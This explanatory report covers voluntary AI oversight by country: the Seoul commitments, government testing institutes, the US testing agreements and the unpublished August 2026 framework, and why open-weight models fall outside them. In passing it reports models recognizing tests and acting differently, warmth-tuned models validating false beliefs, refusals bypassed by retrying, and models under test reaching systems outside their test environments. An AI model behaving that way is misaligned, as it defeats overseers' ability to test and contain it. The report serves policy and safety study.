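# Voluntary AI oversight by country and the developers it leaves out

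## What voluntary AI oversight covers and what a blind spot is

In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for asking American developers to show the government their most powerful AI models before release. The framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some of the most widely used strong models are Chinese and open-weight, and they are released without that review.

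The American framework is one example of voluntary oversight, in which developers choose to accept outside scrutiny of their models or to publish safety promises, with no legal penalty for staying out. Other examples are the commitments that developers signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the joint pledges of Chinese AI companies. Each draws its participants mainly from some countries, but the models cross borders easily. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science on which experts from over thirty countries and international bodies advised, points out that an AI system may cause harm far from the country where it was built.

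All these regimes respond to the same imbalance of information. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, while governments, researchers and users mostly do not.

### Kinds of scrutiny

Frontier developers are companies or laboratories whose models are among the most capable in the world. Most of what anyone knows about a new frontier model starts with its developer's own tests. These include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses. The most important tests for safety are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act beyond human control. The developer is well placed to run these evaluations because it can test early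 versions of the model and switch off safeguards, which are measures against misuse such as trained refusals, monitoring and account bans.

These tests sometimes change what a company does. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But a clean result shows only that the testers found nothing. Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out the most a model can do, understates its capability. Models have also become more likely to recognize a test and behave differently than in real use. Outsiders who cannot repeat the tests have to rely on the developer's account, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, warns that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report.

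A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities would trigger which safeguards. It usually relies on conditional promises, such as tightening security and monitoring if tests show that a model can give novices meaningful help with a chemical or biological weapon. Readers can learn from it what the developer considers too dangerous, and critics can later hold the company to it. The promises vary by developer. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared in February 2026, Meta promised not to release a model that it rated as high risk, OpenAI promised to halt development at its "critical" level until safeguards met a set standard, and NVIDIA required approval from a business unit leader or an independent committee once its risk score was high enough. All twelve developers in that comparison were from the United States, Canada, South Korea or the United Arab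 Emirates. A framework cannot show whether the company follows it. No standard outside audit exists, and an earlier study of voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

A developer reports results for a particular model in a system card, published with the model. The card covers the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it applied, so a reader can see which dangers the developer looked for and roughly what it found. The developer decides what to include. Stanford HAI found that developers no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, dataset size or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

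Pre-release access lets an outside tester, from a government body or an independent organisation, use a model before the public can. Findings are most useful at this stage because the developer can still delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. Government testers may also understand some threats better than companies do. Bengio and colleagues note, in discussing model theft, that developers lack the classified threat intelligence governments hold. But testers get only the access the developer grants, which may mean a few days, a limited set of tools or a version with its safeguards on, and red teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the terms can also decline.

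Outsiders can also test a model after release, which is too late to affect the release but requires no agreement with the developer if the weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, did this with two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares both with a range of closed models on the same hacking tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks. The testers concluded that the open models performed like the best closed models of four to seven months before. Because one team ran the same tasks on every model, the comparison is better than any a reader could assemble from separate system cards. The team acknowledged that it had not tuned its methods to the open models, so it probably understated their abilities slightly, and that the result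 covers only hacking.

Incident reports record cases in which an AI system has caused harm, directly or indirectly. They can reveal problems that testers did not anticipate. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Reporting works only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to the model and knows where to send the report. When a user runs a downloaded model on a private machine, the developer has no logs to search.

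### Closed and open-weight models

People can use a closed model only through services that its developer controls, such as a chat website or a paid programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. An outsider can therefore test an open-weight model for months and still not know what data it was trained on.

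Releasing a model's weights is permanent because copies spread. A hosting platform can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it, pass it on or upload it elsewhere. The developer also loses most of its means of control, since it cannot watch for misuse, ban accounts or make anyone install a corrected version. The main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but people with access to the weights can often undo it. UK AISI found that the recent open models it tested put up little resistance anyway. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

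If an outsider finds a serious flaw in a closed model a month after launch, the developer can patch the service or withdraw it. The same finding about an open-weight model can inform defenders and improve the next version, but the developer can't fix the copies already in circulation. Pre-release testing therefore matters more for open-weight models. It also has to go further, because testers need to know what the model can do after an attacker has retrained it. OpenAI adversarially retrained its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that they still fell short of its threshold for high capability. Developers can also partly reduce the risk by removing dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though it can also remove some useful knowledge.

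Openness also helps oversight. Anyone with enough computing power can examine the model itself without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot quietly change it during the examination. Researchers in poorer countries gain access they would not otherwise have, and some kinds of safety research need the weights.

The blind spot is urgent because open models are now only months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a single index of benchmark results. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The index reduces many abilities to one number, and Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

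### Frontier developers by country

American companies build the strongest closed models, and Chinese companies build most of the strongest open-weight ones. Other countries have fewer capable developers, and their models are generally weaker.

| Country | Main developers (model families) | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama, Muse), xAI (Grok), Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA (Nemotron) | Leading models closed; some open-weight releases, such as Ergo and Nemotron |
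| China | DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), MiniMax, Tencent (Hunyuan), Xiaomi (MiMo), StepFun (Step) | Mostly open-weight |
| South Korea | LG AI Research (K-EXAONE), SK Telecom (A.X), Upstage (Solar), Motif Technologies, Naver | The state backs the first three |
| France | Mistral | Open-weight models for business customers |
| Canada | Cohere (Command) | Systems that customers can run privately; a recent deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha |
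| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Has published a safety framework |

The counts governments like to quote show the same order. The Korea Times (2026) gave Stanford's figures for "notable" models in 2025 as 50 for the United States, 30 for China, five for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France and the United Kingdom. A model can qualify as notable by being widely cited or expensive to train, so the count reflects the breadth of a country's industry more than who is at the frontier. Performance also partly supports South Korea's third place. Money Today (2026) reported in August that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis considered the country a solid third. A week earlier, the government had cut its national model programme to three teams. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, noted that the government dropped Motif Technologies despite the start-up's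 strong results on global benchmarks.

Models rank differently by usage than by capability. In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models, were Chinese. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, these six handled about 111 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), against 19 trillion for the three American models. Most of the top models were "Flash" versions, the lighter and cheaper members of their families. The figures don't measure world market share, because OpenRouter misses everything that goes through a company's own website, app or programming interface, which is how most people use ChatGPT or Claude. They do show that many software developers outside China build on Chinese models. Chinese models also made up 41 percent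 of downloads over the preceding year on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, ahead of the American share (Hugging Face, 2026).

### Blind spots

A blind spot is a risk-relevant fact about a model that people who could be harmed by it, or could act on it, have no reliable way to learn. The definition is relative to people. If officials in Washington know that a model can plan a certain kind of attack, and a power company in Brazil that is exposed to the attack has no means of finding out, the fact is a blind spot for the power company. Four questions help to locate such gaps for any given model:

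1. Does an outsider test it before release?
2. Does anyone publish the results?
3. Can a reader compare those results across countries?
4. Can a finding or an incident reach the other side?

Outside testing is assessed by how independent the testers are and when they test. Whether the results are published is a separate question, since a tester may share its findings only with the developer and its own government. Even published results may be of little use to a foreign reader. Two laboratories may both report that their models fall below a danger threshold when they used different tasks, different thresholds and different amounts of effort to elicit the models' capabilities. Users can also sometimes get around safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in the training data, so a reassuring result in English is somewhat less informative for a Korean or Swahili speaker than it seems.

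Passing a finding to the other side requires someone to receive it and a reason for both parties to trust the exchange. If British testers discovered that a Chinese open-weight model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, the developer could use the information for its next version, and health authorities in both countries could use it immediately. But the details may be classified, or the testers may fear that sharing them would teach others the method. A Chinese team with a finding about an American model would face the same obstacles.

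A model that nobody has tested is different from one whose test results nobody has disclosed. When UK AISI published its comparison in the summer of 2026, it had not yet run its hacking tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 because the weights were not out, so there were no results to disclose. The American framework, by contrast, was finished but not disclosed. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reported its completion in August, but the White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The exemption for open-weight models is publicly known only because three people familiar with the policy described it anonymously to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

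Missing tests and unpublished results need different remedies. Testing a model takes testers, computing power and, if the model is closed, access to it. If results already exist, someone has to decide to release them, and there can be good reasons to withhold some, because a full account of how a model helped with an attack is also a set of instructions. Outsiders often cannot tell which problem they face. If a system card has no section on biological weapons, the developer may never have run the test, or may have run it and not published the result.

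## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the network of AI institutes

Governments first tried to reach developers in many countries at once through a series of summits. The UK hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable AI models could do serious harm across borders, and agreed to study the risks together. China had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks earlier. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), Beijing regards the two as complementary and often praises Bletchley.

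Some companies also promised at Bletchley to let governments see their future models before release, but accounts differ on how many. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counts eight companies that agreed to "deepen" access, while Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) mentions four that agreed to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly also cites a late April 2024 Politico report that three of those four had not yet given the British institute the promised access.

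The UK and South Korea held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It led to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are written promises by companies, and to a network of government AI institutes. China did not join the leaders' statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists ten countries and the European Union as parties.

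### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the full text, has eight numbered paragraphs, most of them about thresholds. Each company has to decide at what point a model's severe risks would become intolerable without safeguards, explain how it chose that point and give specific examples. It then has to assess its models before deployment, and during training where appropriate, to see how close they are to the threshold, and describe the safeguards that would keep the risk down and the procedure it will follow if a model reaches the threshold. If no safeguard is enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

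A company might set its threshold at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. Under the commitments, it would test for that ability, add refusals and monitoring if the model came close, and test again. If people could still get the instructions out of the model, the company would have to shelve it.

The companies had to set all this out in a public safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, which is the only deadline in the text. They also affirmed a longer list of existing practices, including outside red-teaming, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and working toward sharing information.

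The commitments create no body to check compliance. A company may withhold details that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets if it judges the harm of disclosure disproportionate to the benefit. It may also change its approach if it explains the change publicly. The promises apply only to "frontier AI", defined as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory with weaker models could argue that most of the text does not yet apply to it.

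Under the Seoul commitments, companies should share details that they cannot publish with "trusted actors". The only example given is a company's home government, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters, or a body which that government appoints. If the Chinese signatory Zhipu had an alarming result that it could not publish, the obvious recipient would therefore be the Chinese government, and for OpenAI it would be the US government. Companies may also tell a foreign institute, as the Bletchley promise had envisaged, but they have not committed to this. They should also consult their home government, where appropriate, when they set their thresholds.

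### Who signed

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists only one from China, Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Other accounts mention several Chinese signatories because the list grew. Singer counted one in January 2025, which was correct at the time. The update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also lists the American companies Magic and NVIDIA and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax, which brings the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

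| Country | Signed in May 2024 | Added later | Published a safety framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA | 9 of 11 (not IBM or Inflection AI) |
| China | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax | 0 of 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | | 1 of 2 (Naver) |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | | 1 of 2 (G42) |
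| Canada | Cohere | | 1 of 1 |
| France | Mistral | | 0 of 1 |

Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit because they saw that the pledge would be worth much less without the world's second AI power. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not sign, though all three signed a similar domestic pledge in December 2024. Moonshot is also missing from METR's list, as are LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, the three teams that the South Korean government now backs. The commitments therefore do not cover several of the developers whose open-weight models have spread furthest since 2024.

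### Who published a framework

As of December 2025, METR's tracker listed frameworks from twelve signatories. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, had published nothing that METR counted.

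Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, called compliance around the world "patchy" and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the pledge. The tracker supports this finding, but it also shows that a French, an American and an Emirati signatory missed the deadline. Limited resources are not much of an excuse, since Naver, G42 and Cohere all published safety frameworks. Still, foreign readers can look up which capabilities would make a signatory stop for most of the American companies but none of the Chinese ones.

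One record conflicts with the others on Z.ai. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, listed Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented. The July 2026 edition of the same survey, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), lists it as unpublished and urges the company to write one. The earlier entry was probably a mistake, because the institute had Z.ai's own answers to a questionnaire for the new edition, and METR had found no framework either. The 2026 edition, which covers evidence up to 3 June, also lists Mistral as still having no framework.

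Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, has gone further in public statements than the company has in its own documents. Zhang spoke at Seoul about the need for robust safety measures, and in October 2025 signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Signing the letter gives outsiders some idea of Zhang's opinions, but not of what tests Z.ai runs or what result would lead it to hold back a release.

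Among the companies that did publish, the evidence that they follow their frameworks comes largely from the companies themselves. In the 2026 edition, Anthropic is rated as having "substantially implemented" its framework, and the institute attributes that rating to Anthropic's own survey answer. Meta has the same rating, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are rated as still in progress. xAI also had the higher rating in November 2025, based on its own answers, but it did not return the 2026 survey and its rating fell. The drop may reflect the missing survey more than any change inside the company.

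The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it does not commit to following alone. Axios saw the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

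This is not clearly a breach of the Seoul commitments, because companies may revise their approach if they give reasons. But some of the new policies make a pause depend on what competitors do, which gives developers outside the commitments considerable influence over those inside. If an American company will stop only when its serious rivals stop, a rival that has made no commitment can prevent the pause by continuing development. The rival need not be Chinese, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are obvious candidates.

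The signatories' promise to work toward sharing information has also had a narrower result than its wording suggests. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies or what kinds of incident were involved. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable arrangement for xAI or Mistral, and for the Chinese companies it lists only legal duties to report to Chinese authorities. OpenAI can tell Google about a vulnerability through the forum but has no equivalent route to Z.ai, although all three signed the Seoul commitments.

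### The network of government institutes

In an annex to the Seoul Declaration, the leaders also agreed to work toward a network of publicly backed institutes that study and test AI models. The network started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy joined the Seoul Declaration but take part in the network only through the EU.

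The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets the new name as a shift from a narrower concern with institutional safety frameworks toward comparable methods for evaluating capabilities and risks. The UK is coordinating the network in 2026.

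The network's joint tests have been modest. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, summarises two of them. In the first, the members used testing software from Singapore and the UK to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B through school mathematics problems, reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions in several languages. They found that testing in several languages was feasible, but that the institutes first needed to align their methods. Otherwise they could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the model or from how an institute had run the test.

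The second test dealt more directly with safety. Members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 on benchmarks for harmful answers and hacking, and ran tests in ten languages. They concluded that grading was inherently subjective, translations were imperfect and automated scoring had limits. An automatic grader that reads a language poorly may miss a dangerous answer written in it. According to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Singapore, Japan and the UK led the multilingual exercise. The department lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant.

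Developers had released the weights of all three models, so the institutes needed no special access. They could also have included a Chinese model with released weights without asking anyone, but they did not. The tests were not meant to discover whether any particular model was dangerous, and the members learned mostly about testing itself. That may help a reader compare results from two institutes later, but a power company or a health ministry learns nothing from it about a new model.

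The network has since turned to written guidance. In February 2026 it announced points of agreement. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should, among other things, state their objectives, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, estimate their uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) followed in July. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its topics include how to make the settings and scoring of two evaluations comparable and how to improve elicitation over repeated attempts. If evaluators adopted the July guidance widely, British and Japanese results on the same model would be roughly comparable.

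How much evaluators should tell each other and the public was still an open question in February. The Canadian institute has since argued for as much transparency as possible, with "selective disclosure" for material such as chemical and biological test questions or techniques for getting past safeguards. This seems sensible, but the withheld material would often be what a foreign government most needed, and the guidance covers method without giving institutes a channel for passing on secret findings.

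China is not a member of the network, perhaps partly because it had no comparable institute when the network started. It launched the China AI Safety and Development Association three months later, on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Elmgren and colleagues describe the association as a coalition of existing bodies, with no dedicated staff or budget of its own as of October 2025. It was built mainly to represent China in international discussions, not to test models.

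Politics is the larger obstacle. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists among the American reasons for taking part the aim to "counter authoritarian influence". It would be difficult to invite a Chinese institute on those terms. In March 2025 the US government also added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the Chinese association, to its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign organisations. Elmgren and colleagues point out that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but they expect it to discourage technical exchanges where the limits are unclear.

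Shanghai AI Lab, another member of the Chinese association, nevertheless used UK AISI's Inspect software for the frontier risk evaluations it published in 2025. Anyone can download Inspect, so the lab did not need to belong to the network to use similar methods. Membership would add discussion among the people who run the tests, and perhaps a Chinese model in the next joint exercise.

### Paris, New Delhi and the call for mandatory testing

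The summits have become broader and less concerned with safety. Bletchley was an "AI Safety Summit", Paris in February 2025 an "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi in February 2026 an "AI Impact Summit". The deadline for the safety frameworks promised at Seoul fell at the Paris summit. Checking compliance was then left to civil-society groups. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, notes that they released a tracker of the Seoul commitments after the deadline.

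Singer had hoped that Paris would bring many more Chinese companies into the commitments, but only MiniMax and 01.AI joined, and neither had published a framework by the end of that year. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency. China signed the summit's closing declaration, but the United States and the UK, which had led the work on frontier risks, declined.

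The technical work continued as the summits took place. The network planned to meet again at New Delhi to compare lessons and agree on priorities, and it met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference. It intends to work next on evaluating agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Some governments now doubt that voluntary commitments are enough. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. A mandatory system would solve the problem of signatories that never publish what they promised, but it would have the same difficulty with membership, because a treaty binds only the states that join it.

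### The International AI Safety Report

China does take part in the *International AI Safety Report*, another product of the Bletchley summit. Governments at Bletchley backed the idea of a scientific review, and ministers at Seoul agreed to support further editions. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the purpose is to give policymakers worldwide a shared, science-based understanding of the risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the writing, and the advisory panel includes a Chinese nominee.

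The writers review published research, company documents and the results of outside tests. They do not test models themselves and have no right to see unreleased ones. Officials in Beijing and London can start their policy arguments from this shared account of what the evidence supports. This helps in negotiations, where each side might otherwise suspect the other of exaggerating a risk for commercial reasons.

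The review depends on what developers choose to publish, though. Its comparison of safety frameworks covered no Chinese developer, and at the time no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had published a framework. If DeepSeek's own tests had failed to rule out that a model would help with biological weapons, and the company had kept the result private, the report would not have given the Chinese nominee or anyone else on the panel a way to find out.

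## The United States: testing by agreement before release

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to share sensitive findings with "trusted actors" such as their home government. American developers can now do this before they release a model by signing a testing agreement with a technical body in the Commerce Department. Since August 2026, they can also enter a review in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

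### The testing agreements

The technical body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities and, in May 2026, added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI.

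By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model can do without first getting past its refusals. This removes one reason tests can understate a model's abilities. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

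The public learns much less about the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about them. In June, officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story. CAISI also tests some Chinese models without an agreement with their developers, so such a pause limits what the public can learn about those models too.

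Not every large American developer had joined by the summer. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) described the White House pressing Meta in late June to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google already did.

### From a cancelled signing to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the administration began to prepare a more formal review. It had a draft order ready by 20 May, when Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) described the order's two parts, one on cyber defence and one on "covered frontier models". Trump cancelled the signing the next day. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way".

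The main change before the signing on 2 June was a shorter review. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials whom the drafters of the framework must consult.

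The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, lead the work on a classified benchmark of hacking ability and on the threshold for a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
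3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

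The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. A developer may decline any step that involves it, and by its own terms the order cannot be read to authorise mandatory licensing.

Breaking Defense (2026) observes that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's part in the system, because the order tells the agency to build a benchmark for AI models. That instruction does not limit the benchmark to models that developers have submitted, or to American ones. The NSA could download a Chinese open-weight model and score it like any other, and the US government may well know more about such models than it publishes.

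The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that gave dangerous help with a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks more broadly, so a developer that has signed one might still have such a model tested, but the order does not provide for it.

Secrecy has an obvious justification here, since a published benchmark would show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* accepts this but notes that the public will not learn how models score, though participating companies will presumably learn their own models' results. Even the engineers who built a model may not find out its score if they lack security clearance.

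The order tries to help some of the people at risk. It directs CISA to make defensive tools available to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and it creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. A foreign utility would benefit from a patch to software it also uses, but the order gives it no way to learn what a model can do.

### The unpublished framework

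The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the final version to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that the companies were largely relying on memory of its contents.

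Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people who attended. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses a national security risk, and that the framework does not clearly define either condition. One source told Axios that, in practice, the government assumes companies know when they are building a frontier model. The classified threshold may settle doubtful cases, but a developer must first decide that its model is worth bringing forward.

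The order requires terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Leaks suggest these include storing models in high-security environments, limiting which staff can use them and keeping detailed access logs. The precautions are sensible because a government store of unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over versions close to the public release. Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate picture of what users will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix serious problems.

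Several other points remain open or unpublished:

- the benchmark and the threshold, which the order classifies
- the trusted partners, and whether foreign governments can be among them
- the companies that take part
- any findings about a particular model

The White House did not include a process for companies to report incidents publicly. This gap mattered in practice because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

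No public evidence shows that allied governments know more than the press. For *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios asked the European Union and the UK about trusted partners. The EU declined to comment, and the UK did not reply.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework's text. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four agencies over the secrecy. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

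### Who falls outside

The exemption covers open-weight models from any country, including Amazon's Ergo, Kimi and GLM. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

A foreign developer of a closed model could submit it for testing, but has little reason to. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the sources of Washington's influence over companies: procurement, research funding, classified contracts, export controls and access to infrastructure programmes. An American company that wants to sell to the Pentagon has to care about all of them, while a Chinese laboratory can expect almost none of the benefits. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces",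 and that China does not care about that.

Voluntary testing also leaves out some American companies. Those without the most advanced systems will probably not qualify. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that firms that officials never briefed may not volunteer because they know too little about the terms.

| Model | August framework | Other ways for Washington to learn about it |
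|---|---|---|
| American, closed | Covered if the developer volunteers and the NSA judges it above the threshold | CAISI agreements |
| American, open-weight | Exempt | CAISI agreements, if the developer has one; tests after release |
| Foreign, closed | Possible on paper, with little incentive | Tests through the public service |
| Foreign, open-weight | Exempt | Tests after release |

The administration has considered other measures against Chinese models, including a trade blacklisting, an official warning against their use, and an order letting American companies host the models only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. These measures might reduce Americans' exposure to a dangerous model, but most would not show whether a model was dangerous.

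### The dispute over the open-weight exemption

The White House has not explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two likely reasons. Users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so a safety review of it would be of limited use. The administration also wants American companies to release more open models and compete with cheap Chinese ones. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has said he wants American open models to be the world's preferred choice.

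The first reason is the more serious defence, because it implies that open releases need different controls. Developers cannot enforce refusals or monitor use once a model has been downloaded, so control has to come from elsewhere, such as rules for companies that host or use the model, or fixes to the systems an attacker would target. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who spoke to Axios, similarly treats the framework as a tool for cooperation before release, and the use of Chinese models as a separate dispute about access and procurement.

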